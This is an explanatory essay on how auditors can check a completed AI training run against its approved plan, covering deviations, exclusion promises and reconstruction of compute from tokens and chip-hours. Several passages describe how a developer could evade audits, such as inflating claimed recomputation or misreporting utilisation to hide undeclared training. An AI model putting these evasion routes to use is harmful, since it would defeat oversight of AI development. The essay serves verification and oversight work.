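# Checking That a Completed AI Training Run Matched Its Approved Plan

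## What it means to check a training run after the fact

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The organisation that makes it is called the developer. During training, the developer's software works through a huge quantity of text and tasks and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well on them. Governments may want a say in a training run before it begins. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early paper on enforcing rules about AI training, counted approval requirements among the rules that a state could impose on large runs. If a reviewer accepts a description of a run, with its limits and promises, that description becomes the approved plan. Some months later, the developer reports that the run is over and that it followed the plan. An auditor, who checks this report, has the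 plan and the finished model and must judge whether the model came from the process the plan describes.

A model's weights don't list the data or training steps that produced them. Repeating the run would take as much computing as the original, and Shavit notes that hardware noise would make even two faithful repetitions diverge. So the auditor works from the evidence the run left: logs, saved copies of the model, chip records, bills, and what the staff remember.

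### How developers make a frontier model

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of training six open models, the largest with about 375 billion weights. The team prepared the data first, gathering web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, generating roughly ten trillion tokens of synthetic text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and choosing the proportions in which to mix the sources.

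Pretraining, the long first stage, comes next. In each step, the model predicts each next token in a stretch of text, and a rule called the optimiser uses the prediction errors to make a small change to every weight. The largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 steps, each on about 34 million tokens. A shorter stage, called mid-training, then continued in the same way on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including much longer documents. During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and usually of the optimiser's state at one moment, so that the team doesn't have to restart the whole run after a crash.

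Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In fine-tuning, the model learns from demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, such as repairing a program or finding a fact with a search engine. A grader, which may be code or another model, scores each attempt, called a rollout. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader therefore determines what the model learns at this stage, and a small edit to it can change the result even if the tasks and chips stay the same.

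These stages have no fixed order. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five experts in fields such as search and scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights into one model, which took a few minutes, and fine-tuned the result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes fine-tuning each expert before its reinforcement learning, then training a single model to imitate them all. A plan that mentions only "fine-tuning and reinforcement learning" would fit both procedures.

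All this takes thousands of chips, partly for memory but mostly for arithmetic. The K2 Team kept its master copy of the weights at four bytes each, about 1.5 terabytes for the largest model, on chips that hold 141 gigabytes apiece. Storing that copy alone would take eleven chips, with no room left for the optimiser's state or for calculation. Training compute is usually measured in total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. According to mid-2026 figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Shavit puts the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip, at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, one chip would need nearly 16,000 years, and 100,000 chips would need 58 days, or about 139 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip reserved for one hour, busy or idle). Real runs take longer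 because chips operate well below peak speed. Using fewer chips would lengthen the run further, and Epoch AI estimates that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense.

This scale helps auditors somewhat, since a hundred thousand chips are hard to hide. But Shavit points out that training a model for good purposes takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two may differ only in code and data.

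### Honest runs are untidy

The K2-Horizon records also show that an honest training run can include many rollbacks and much discarded work. During pretraining of the largest model, the run went back 40 times to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one, usually after a sudden jump in the loss, the measure of prediction error. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps. At one point, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before the engineers went further back. The finished model comes only from the branches the team kept, but a faithful record must also include the abandoned branches because the chips computed them too.

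Some changes were deliberate. After 210,000 steps, the team switched to a new data mixture, discarded the optimiser's state and continued from the weights alone. When a reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics made the smallest model's outputs lose their variety, the team alternated mathematics with coding instead.

If a reviewer had approved a plan that named the first data mixture, the switch would have been a deviation, which is any difference between the approved plan and what the developer did. If the developer had also recorded and justified the change before or during the run, it would have been an amendment as well. A deviation is material if it is large or important enough that the reviewer might have decided differently. The K2 Team had no such reviewer, and its report is a scientific publication, but the example suggests that almost every long run will contain deviations.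 An auditor mostly has to find out which ones the developer recorded and which are material.

### Following the plan, having a good plan, and being safe

Confirming that a run followed its plan does not show that the plan was a good one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this point about technical rules in general in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, noting that even firm proof that a developer stayed below a computing limit leaves open whether the limit addressed the danger that worried people. A developer can follow a plan exactly and still produce a model with a dangerous skill that the plan's reviewer failed to foresee.

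Confirming that a run matched its plan doesn't show that the model is safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, that the risk from the same checkpoint varies with the filters around it, the tools it can use and the instructions it receives. Those can change the day after an audit. A run might also break its plan and still produce a harmless model.

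The narrow question of whether the run matched its plan still matters, partly because the reviewer assessed only the run in the plan. If the developer did something else, nobody has reviewed the model that now exists. Tests of behaviour also leave gaps that only the model's training history can fill. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that is easy to misuse. Its safeguards may always have been too weak, or later fine-tuning may have removed them. A test may show the same failure in both cases, though the developer's responsibility is quite different.

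### Error, carelessness and concealment

A training run may deviate from its plan because of honest error, carelessness or concealment. In honest error, people mean to follow the plan but get something wrong. For example, a settings file might point to last month's dataset, or a bug might let the grader score reasoning that the plan excluded from grading. People are careless when they don't take reasonable steps to notice a deviation, for example if nobody compares the dataset with the plan or the team stops keeping logs. In concealment, someone knows about the deviation and hides it.

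After an honest error, the developer's own files usually still show what happened. If the team used the wrong dataset, the log contains that dataset's name, and an auditor can find it by comparing the log with the plan, probably with the developer's help. Careless teams keep less complete records, so the auditor also has to learn how people worked, through interviews and samples of the records that do exist. If the developer may be hiding something, its files are suspect, because a developer that secretly added training can write a log that omits it. In that case, it helps to have evidence that the developer does not control, or that it locked against changes before it had a reason to lie.

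The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose follow much the same progression. A first-level audit lasts a few weeks, relies heavily on the company's own statements and cannot detect intentional concealment. Second-level auditors have months of access to samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing, and staff from several departments. They can catch negligence and sloppiness, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Third-level auditors have full access over several years and should catch most concealment. Only the fourth level is designed to catch a determined and well-funded cheat. The paper loosely estimates the cost at $300,000–$600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the top two. In January 2026 it judged the third level very difficult at best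 and the fourth infeasible.

Designers of checks often begin by assuming a dishonest developer. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a developer that may gain by breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption is sensible for deterrence, since a good chance of detection is enough to put such a developer off, but it poorly describes a team that hasn't noticed a bug and so can't be deterred. Auditors who plan only for cheating could spend their budget on tamper-proof hardware and never check the settings file for mistakes.

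Missing checkpoints can result from routine housekeeping, carelessness or concealment. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and later deleted most of them to save storage, usually keeping one in every 5,000 steps. Over 450,000 steps, that leaves roughly 90 of 1,800 checkpoints. These deletions were routine, but missing checkpoints would suggest carelessness if a plan had required the developer to keep them and nobody had changed the deletion settings, or concealment if someone had selectively deleted those that showed the effects of an unapproved dataset.

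### Checking at home and checking a rival

Shavit was the first to clearly describe two settings for such checks. In domestic oversight, a government checks companies within its borders. In international oversight, states or international bodies check companies and governments in other countries, much as American inspectors examined Russian missiles under the START treaties. Most later technical work addresses international oversight. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) in effect ask how the United States and China could check on each other, and they assume that a cheater would have the resources of a state.

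An auditor backed by a government starts from a better position. Shavit notes that regulators can require companies to keep records and can bring civil and criminal penalties. They can also enter a data centre on their own territory without a treaty, and Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The state can protect an employee who reports a violation, whereas under the agreements between countries that Baker and colleagues discuss, informants may need protection from their own governments. Where the law punishes false statements, the developer's report that it followed the plan has some value as evidence, because whoever signs it risks punishment. Governments could have these powers, but in practice outside assessors who see non-public material mostly do so under contracts negotiated with the developer, which Brundage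 and colleagues say gives the developer substantial influence over timing, scope and publication.

The likely cheater in the domestic case, a company, is also weaker than a hostile government, which could force several firms to pool their chips for a secret run or tamper with chips before installation. A company acting alone would struggle to do either. But it has unlimited physical access to its own chips, which Shavit warns is enough to defeat their built-in protections. It is unclear how much simpler the domestic problem is, and Scher and Thiergart list an analysis of domestic regulation and less capable adversaries as future work.

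Domestic auditors who can inspect a developer's files must also protect them. Weights, training data and code are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a firm may reasonably fear that an auditor who also works for its rivals will pass some of them on. Brundage and colleagues borrow a remedy from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads confidential files and stays out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. They add on-site reading rooms, non-disclosure agreements and professional sanctions for leaks. Rival states cannot rely on a shared court to enforce such protections, which is why the international proposals put so much effort into hardware that reveals only a test result.

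Due process matters most when a developer refuses to cooperate. Shavit treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. Brundage and colleagues are more careful, saying that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access "without adequate justification". They also call for a fair way to settle disputes and a chance for the company to correct factual errors. The qualification about justification is needed because privacy law, for instance, can restrict who may see some datasets. An auditor therefore has to establish whether the developer chose to withhold a record or was legally barred from producing it.

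### Declared and undeclared computing

Everything so far concerns the run that the developer has told the auditor about. Baker and colleagues divide the whole task in two: check that the declared uses of computing comply with the rules, and check that there are no undeclared ones. Each half splits again, and the result fits an approved plan quite well:

| What the auditor must establish | How a developer could fail |
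|---|---|
| The declared run happened as described | It submits a false account of the training |
| The run, as described, complies with the plan | It honestly reports a dataset that the plan excluded, and hopes nobody notices |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work in secret | It trains a second model on chips that it reported as serving customers |
| No large data centres or collections of chips are missing from the declaration | It trains at a site the auditor has never heard of |

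A regime is about as strong as its weakest row, since a rational cheat will choose the easiest method of evasion. Later researchers have adopted the scheme and specialised in particular rows. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. It concentrates on the first and third rows, and leaves to others the choice of rules and the test of whether a declared workload complies.

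An auditor with one plan and one model still needs the bottom half of the table. Baker and colleagues accept that narrower claims, such as a positive statement about how a developer used its chips, need fewer checks. But a plan often includes promises about what the developer will not do, and inspecting the declared run cannot confirm those. Undeclared work can also feed into the approved model. A developer could secretly train a second model and use its answers as fine-tuning data, and the declared run would still look normal. Developers have plenty of other computing in which to hide such work, because final training runs account for only part of their spending on research computing. Epoch AI has compared spending on final runs with total research computing spending for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed the total in stock-market filings.

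Small amounts of training may escape these checks. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They say their methods could support a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because the last few per cent may take too little computing to notice. This is a problem for anyone checking a run against its plan, because some of the changes that matter most are small. For example, all of the post-training on the largest K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days, and the merge that produced its combined weights took minutes.

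## Turning an approved plan into claims that can be checked

Developers write training plans largely in prose, which leaves room for argument afterwards. "We will filter out hazardous biology" could mean that the developer used software to search every document, or that it blocked a dozen websites. Before an auditor can test a plan, the reviewer and the developer have to break it into separate claims, each precise enough for evidence to prove it false. They should do this before approval, while neither side knows which reading will suit it later.

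Shavit lists properties of a run that monitoring could reveal: total compute, the contents of the data, settings such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. A rule can also combine these properties. In one of Shavit's examples, a developer may not train a model past a set score if the developer has used more than a set amount of reinforcement learning to teach it to write code.

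### An example plan

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion active parameters (the weights used for each token, which in many large models are only some of the total). Pretraining will cover 50 trillion tokens and reinforcement learning another 2 trillion. The run will use 100,000 H100-class chips and no more than 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The developer promises to filter hazardous biology texts out of the training data. It also promises that graders will never see the reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. The plan names a set of safety demonstrations for fine-tuning and requires a pause for testing halfway through pretraining.

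Most of this translates into claims of four kinds:

| In the plan | A claim that an auditor could test | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion pretraining tokens | The steps that led to the finished model used 49–51 trillion tokens | Quantity |
| Cap of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | All computing for the run, including abandoned branches, stayed under the cap | Quantity |
| 100,000 H100-class chips | No more than 100,000 such chips worked on the run at any time | Quantity |
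| Safety demonstrations | Every item in the named set appears in the fine-tuning batches | Inclusion |
| Hazardous biology filtered out | No document that fails the agreed test entered any training batch | Exclusion |
| Graders never see reasoning | No grader's input held text from the model's reasoning field | Exclusion |
| Pause for testing | Training stopped at 25 trillion tokens and resumed only after the agreed tests | Procedure |

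A quantity needs a counting rule as well as a number. The first two rows use different counting rules because the token figure describes the finished model, while the cap covers everything the chips did. An inclusion is easier to confirm, because the auditor can look for the named data in the batches. But a dataset that appears once among trillions of tokens may have no effect, so a careful reviewer would also state how often it should appear in training. For a procedure, the order of events matters. A test report proves little if the developer wrote it after training had resumed, or if nobody had agreed beforehand what would happen if the model failed the test.

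### Why exclusions need a complete record

An auditor can confirm that a training run included something by finding it, but confirming that the run excluded something requires knowing that it appears nowhere. A sample that contains none of it shows only that it is uncommon.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has accidentally broken an exclusion of this sort. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the incidents ("CoT" is chain of thought, or written reasoning). A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected two earlier models. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, judges that someone who read 100 random samples of the graders' exact input would probably have caught it. At a rate of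 8 per cent, a random set of 100 samples would contain no affected episodes only about once in 4,000 tries. But a separate error in one of those earlier models affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of episodes. A hundred samples would have at most a 1 per cent chance of including an affected episode, and reaching a 95 per cent chance would require at least 30,000. Redwood adds that this smaller error could still have influenced behaviour, since the affected episodes fell near the end of training.

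Text poses the same problem on a larger scale. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that Marin, a project that trains language models in public, began the data work for its largest model with 18.71 billion documents. If one in a million of these were hazardous, there would be nearly 19,000 hazardous documents, and a random sample of 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of missing them all.

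Even a huge sample covers only the records that the auditor receives. If the developer leaves out one dataset or one week of training, sampling the rest won't reveal what was in it. Shavit addresses this partly by having the developer prove which runs it did carry out, which helps to show that it did not carry out a forbidden one. The same reasoning applies within a single run. If the auditor can account for every batch, and software has tested every document in every batch, the auditor can conclude that the run did not use the excluded data, but a missing batch would leave this unproven.

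The test also needs a definition. Held describes one for a different exclusion, which keeps the answers to benchmark tests out of the training data. The Marin software looks for exact matches of 13 consecutive words and removes every document it flags, which came to 13.66 billion tokens. Anyone with the data and the benchmarks can repeat that test and get the same result, but a paraphrased answer would pass. A test like this would probably miss more in hazardous biology, since no list of forbidden phrases covers the subject. The promise about the reasoning field is also narrower than its purpose. Redwood notes that Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer, which graders are allowed to see, so a developer could keep the promise and still reward some reasoning.

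It also matters whether the claim concerns the filter or the data. In 2025 the Marin team trained a model with 32 billion parameters, and late in the run it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Marin's retrospective on the model traces this to a file of GSM8K test questions in the training data. The team had already changed its software to drop the file, but the cluster still held a copy of the dataset prepared before the change. An auditor who read only the filter code would have found no problem. The leak was discovered because the questions were in an unusual format, which made the model worse at the standard version. A leak that raised the score by a few points might not have been investigated.

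### Why honest runs depart from their plans

Some departures from an approved plan begin with broken hardware. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 models, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, or almost nine a day. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and the team traced about 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. Training speed also varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day because the chips slowed in the midday heat.

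*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives a more recent rate of 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, from a job on about 32,000 chips. If the example run has eight chips to a server, it needs 12,500 servers, and at that rate it would have about 29 interruptions a day, or about 1,200 over six weeks. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) explains that after each interruption a job normally has to repeat the steps since its last checkpoint, which adds to the compute but not to the finished model's token count. The 2026 paper also describes silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. These cases often have to be investigated by hand, and a log that nobody has falsified can still contain undetected ones.

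Other departures are decisions. The 32B model is a good case because Marin published what went wrong. The main changes to the run were:

| Training step | What changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 18,500 | Three groups of chips instead of four, and a batch about 6 per cent smaller | Spare chips ran short |
| 21,010 | A different type of chip, and the original batch size | The first type was no longer reliably available |
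| 56,400 | A tighter limit on the size of each update's gradient | Sudden jumps in the loss |
| 72,200 | A further filter on unusually large updates | The jumps continued |
| 80,000 | A new architecture, with an extra normalisation step in the attention layers | The jumps became unavoidable |
| 160,000 | A second attempt at the final stage, with new shuffling and different mathematics data | The leaked test questions and badly mixed batches |
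| 174,000 | An added dataset of Python code | An adjustment to the higher-quality part of the data mix |

Between the fourth and fifth rows, the team tried rebuilding the optimiser's state and then replacing the optimiser. Neither worked for long, so it discarded both attempts and went back to step 80,000. Training with the new architecture reused the old weights, recovered from the switch within about 10 billion tokens, and had no more spikes.

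Marin ties each phase to a numbered public issue, the experiment's name and a link to its data, and gives the step at which most changes took effect. Its working log of the spikes shows the evidence the team had when it chose its fixes. This is more than most auditors could expect, but the record still has weaknesses. The team accidentally switched off the filter on large updates for a few thousand steps, somewhere between steps 74,000 and 80,000. Because this was an accident, the team could not have logged it in advance as a decision.

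The counting rule can determine whether a run exceeds its compute cap. Marin gives about 6.44 trillion tokens for the finished model, leaving out the short experiments (roughly 0.02 trillion) and the whole first attempt at the final stage (1.07 trillion). The chips therefore processed about 17 per cent more tokens than that total. In the example plan, pretraining alone should take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. An extra 17 per cent would bring it to 1.4 × 10²⁶, over the cap, even if the developer had honestly accounted for every token in the finished model.

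### Tolerance, materiality and amendment

A tolerance is the difference from a stated number that the reviewer agrees in advance to disregard. Its width should be based on experience of honest runs. Almost every developer would exceed a compute cap that left no room for restarts, and an auditor who treated every missed date as suspicious would waste a lot of time. For example, Marin's newest model, which has 535 billion parameters, missed its published date harmlessly by finishing pretraining 26 days early. Open Athena, the non-profit that now runs the project, gave the end date as 1 December in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pretraining ended on 5 November. Dial had allowed 15 days of buffer, so the public date probably contained some slack.

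Tolerances can also let important changes go unnoticed. Two per cent of 50 trillion tokens is a trillion tokens, nearly as many as the final stage of the 32B run used. The two attempts at that stage used equal numbers of tokens, but the one with better data and shuffling scored 43 on one programming test, up from 29. So a tolerance on the number of tokens shouldn't excuse a change in the data.

Whether a deviation outside the tolerance is material depends on why the reviewer approved the plan, and the size of the deviation is often a poor guide. When the 32B team moved to a different type of chip, it changed all the run's hardware, yet a reviewer worried about dangerous skills would hardly care, as long as the auditor could still measure how much computing the run used. The leaked file was tiny by comparison, but it would have been material to a reviewer who had planned to rely on GSM8K scores.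 The new architecture is harder to judge. It kept the model's main dimensions and fixed an instability, but it could matter to a reviewer who had based approval on small test models of the old design.

If the tolerance for exclusions is zero, one stray document puts an honest developer in breach, however careful they were. A more workable rule might keep the promise absolute but require only a prompt report and a correction for accidental exposures below a threshold, such as one rollout in 100,000. The threshold would have to be stricter near the end of training, for the reason Redwood gives.

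An amendment changes the plan, much as researchers amend the protocol of a study already under way. The entry should give the old and new terms, the reason, who made the decision and when, and the training step at which the change took effect. An accident that the team discovers afterwards, such as the disabled filter, belongs in the record as a deviation, not an amendment, even if the developer describes it as a choice.

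### Whether a checkable plan is too rigid for research

Researchers may object that a plan strict enough to check would stop them from doing research. Marin's experience with its first large model, which had 8 billion parameters, supports this objection. Marin's retrospective describes five phases of the run, none of them planned in advance. The team started with the best data it had, then changed the data, batch size, learning schedule and chips as new ones became available. It also found mid-run that it had been using position settings from an older model, and corrected them. If a reviewer had held the team to its first plan, it could not have fixed that mistake. If the architecture of the 32B model had been fixed in advance, the team would probably have had to abandon that run at step 80,000.

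The usual reply is that developers can change whatever they need to, as long as they log the change. Marin's later work suggests that this is practical. The team published the 535B model's architecture, data and predicted loss on GitHub, a public site for sharing code (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). It still made changes during the run, and Dial's chart of the loss marks a switch in how the chips exchange data, an update to the data mix, a second phase of that mix, and two extensions of the length of text the model could handle. About two weeks after launch, Hall called the run almost boring. By then, two of the team's earlier runs had finished within 1 per cent of their predicted loss. Dial says this record made the team reluctant to adopt designs that departed far from those runs, so experience seems to make tight plans easier to keep.

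It is unclear how much of that carries over to frontier developers. Marin expects its first release at each new scale to need changes mid-run often, and frontier runs are often the first at their scale. Marin also had no reviewer to satisfy and no commercial secrets to protect, so its openness is weak evidence of how faithfully a reluctant company would log its changes.

Logging alone also isn't enough. Open Athena announced at launch that the team would keep improving the 535B model as it trained. That is sensible for an open research project, but as a term in an approved plan it would permit nearly any change. The reviewer's approval would be worthless, because a developer could stop filtering biology texts as long as it accurately logged the change on the proper form and gave a reason.

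Amendments to the plan need different rules depending on what they change. The developer could make routine repairs, such as a smaller batch or a tighter gradient limit, and log them the same day. Changes to an exclusion, a cap or a testing pause should wait for the reviewer's consent. A team whose run is failing can't simply continue with the old settings while it waits, and leaving 100,000 chips idle wastes 2.4 million chip-hours a day. The reviewer can reduce these delays by approving likely repairs in advance, including a change of architecture if the loss becomes unstable, and by promising to answer any other request within a day or two.

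## Reconstructing the compute a run used

The example plan caps the run at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No meter in a data centre shows that total, so an auditor has to calculate it. One calculation uses the model's size and the number of training tokens, and another uses the number of chips and the hours they ran. The inputs come from different records, such as training logs for the tokens and bills for the chips, so a false figure in one should produce a mismatch between the two totals. An analyst with the right records could probably do the comparison in a few days.

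### Counting from the model

To process a token, a chip multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight. Training also requires working backwards from the prediction error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic: two operations per weight to trace the error to the previous layer, and two more to find how the weight should change. The total is six, so:

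**training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on an open model, credits this rule to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. For the example run, pretraining comes to 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Counting only active parameters matters a great deal for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights. (These blocks are also called experts, but they are different from the separately trained experts that some developers merge.) The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, that was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP using active parameters and 21 times as much using all the parameters.

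Long documents need another correction. The formula leaves out most of the cost of attention, the step that compares each token with earlier ones, and this cost grows with the length of the text. If every layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, attention adds a fraction of roughly:

**layers × text length × width ÷ parameters**

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for a model with 32 billion parameters, whose data, code, checkpoints and logs are public. The model has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, meaning that it uses 5,120 numbers to represent each token. Pretraining used stretches of 8,192 tokens. Attention would therefore add about 8 per cent to the compute if every layer compared each token with all earlier ones in the stretch, but most layers use only the last 4,096, so the figure is nearer 7 per cent. In a later stage, which used stretches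 of 65,536 tokens, the addition could reach 23 per cent, but that stage covered only 100 billion tokens.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware calculation is:

**training FLOP ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation**

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for the model's necessary calculations. Chips lose much of the rest while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, pretraining in the example would take 84 million chip-hours, or 35 days on 100,000 chips. If the bills show about 84 million chip-hours, the two estimates agree.

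This agreement may be no evidence that the declared token count is true. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying tokens per second by six times the model's active parameters and dividing by the chips' peak speed. An auditor who puts that figure into the hardware formula just gets the declared token count back. Suppose a developer reported 40 per cent utilisation but actually reached 48. In the same 84 million chip-hours, it could have trained on 60 trillion tokens and declared 50 trillion, and both calculations would still give 1.2 × 10²⁶.

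The auditor therefore needs a utilisation figure that doesn't depend on the declared tokens, and one source is the chip's own counters. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) multiply the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are working by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. In controlled tests, once the Nvidia team had corrected for padding, the result came within 2 percentage points of the utilisation calculated from the model. The two figures agreed less closely on real jobs, with a correlation of 0.78 across 608 of them.

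Developers can misreport utilisation without intending to deceive. One job on 288 chips had a reported utilisation of 54 per cent, but the counters measured 26 per cent, because the training software had miscounted the operations in an unusual architecture. An auditor who trusted the higher figure would have roughly doubled the hardware-based estimate of compute. Counter readings can also be wrong, since the developer normally runs the software that collects them and could alter them.

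Without counters, an auditor can try to estimate the best utilisation that the developer could have achieved with a given workload and cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports an average of 558 teraFLOP/s on H100s, or 56 per cent of peak, and cites 794.5 teraFLOP/s as the most that the chip can achieve in practice. At 56 per cent utilisation, the example's 84 million chip-hours could deliver about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well over the cap, so chip-hours alone can't show that the developer stayed under it.

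### Reinforcement learning takes more time than arithmetic

Generating rollouts requires only the forward calculation, so it takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a consistent estimate for running a large model. Learning from the rollouts takes the usual 6. For the example's 2 trillion tokens, generation takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and learning takes 4.8 × 10²⁴, for a total of 6.4 × 10²⁴.

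Generation uses chips poorly because the model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Learning is faster because the chip can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together. If generation runs at 5 per cent utilisation and learning at 40 per cent, the example run looks like this:

| Stage | FLOP | Utilisation | Chip-hours |
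|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 40% | 84.3 million |
| Generating rollouts | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 5% | 9.0 million |
| Learning from rollouts | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 40% | 3.4 million |

Generation accounts for a quarter of the operations in reinforcement learning but about 73 per cent of the chip-hours. The 5 per cent is an assumption, but developers do divide their chips in roughly this way:

| Reinforcement learning set-up | Share of chips generating rollouts |
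|---|---|
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) | 67% |
| Olmo 3, 32B model | 71% |
| *FlashNext-RL* (2026) | 75% |
| Beam | 80–84% |

Operations are a better guide to how much the model learned, while chip-hours show how long the developer's hardware was occupied. If the example's developer trained on every rollout a second time, it would add 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and exceed the cap, but total chip-hours would rise by only about 3.5 per cent. Slow tasks have the opposite effect. Olmo 3's learning chips spent 75 per cent of their time waiting for rollouts, which added chip-hours without training the model. An auditor should ask for both measures, with generation and learning listed separately.

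Token counts should likewise separate the tokens a model generated from the tokens it trained on. The Olmo team discarded groups of rollouts that had all received the same score, because the model can't learn from them under the team's training method. Generating those rollouts still took 2 operations per parameter per token. Graders that are large models add more compute.

Reinforcement learning can also take more chip time than pretraining. Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for four weeks. That is about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice what its pretraining used. An auditor who examined only the pretraining bills would have missed most of the chip-hours.

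### Operations the model did not strictly need

Chips often perform more operations than the six-times formula counts, mainly because of recomputation. When the software works backwards from an error, it needs intermediate results from the forward calculation. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises the count from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8, an increase of one third. Scher and Thiergart give an example with a larger increase, in which a developer declares 10²⁵ FLOP and its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The amount of recomputation can vary even within one project. Reflection used none in Beam's pretraining and full recomputation in reinforcement learning on long texts.

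Recomputation is legitimate, but a developer could claim it to hide undeclared training. If counters showed that the example's chips had performed 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in pretraining, either full recomputation or training on 17 trillion undeclared tokens would explain the extra 4 × 10²⁵. The auditor can look for the recomputation setting in the training code, or time a few steps to see whether the chips do the extra work.

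Padding is a smaller source of extra operations. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any gaps with zeros. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average overhead of 2–3 per cent and a maximum of about 9 per cent.

A chip's peak speed depends on number precision. An H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 84 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak would come to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Nvidia team's measure gives the share of the peak but not the number format. The auditor has to get the format from the code, and runs often use more than one.

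Then there are failures. Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days and restarted 103 times. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step, but the chips needed another half hour or so to get back to 90 per cent of their normal speed. Only 77 per cent of the 21.9 days went into steps that the team kept. These effects show up differently in each measure:

| What happens | Declared tokens × 6 × parameters | Operations performed | Chip-hours |
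|---|---|---|---|
| Chips wait for a restart | Same | Same | Higher |
| The team repeats lost steps or abandons a branch | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Software recomputes results | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Training uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | Same | Same | Lower |
| The developer hides extra training | Same | Higher | Higher |

Hidden training, recomputation and abandoned branches look the same in the compute totals. An auditor can use the totals to detect a discrepancy, but needs the logs to explain it.

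### Reconciling a real run

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model is a good test because so much about it is public. Its main pretraining stage used 5.5 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5.5 × 10¹²) = 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.13 × 10²⁴ FLOP counting attention.

Ettinger and colleagues report that this stage took about 9.5 days on 512 H100s and then 35 days on 1,024, which comes to 977,000 chip-hours. At the 41 per cent utilisation they report, that is 1.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 26 per cent more than the model-based estimate with attention included.

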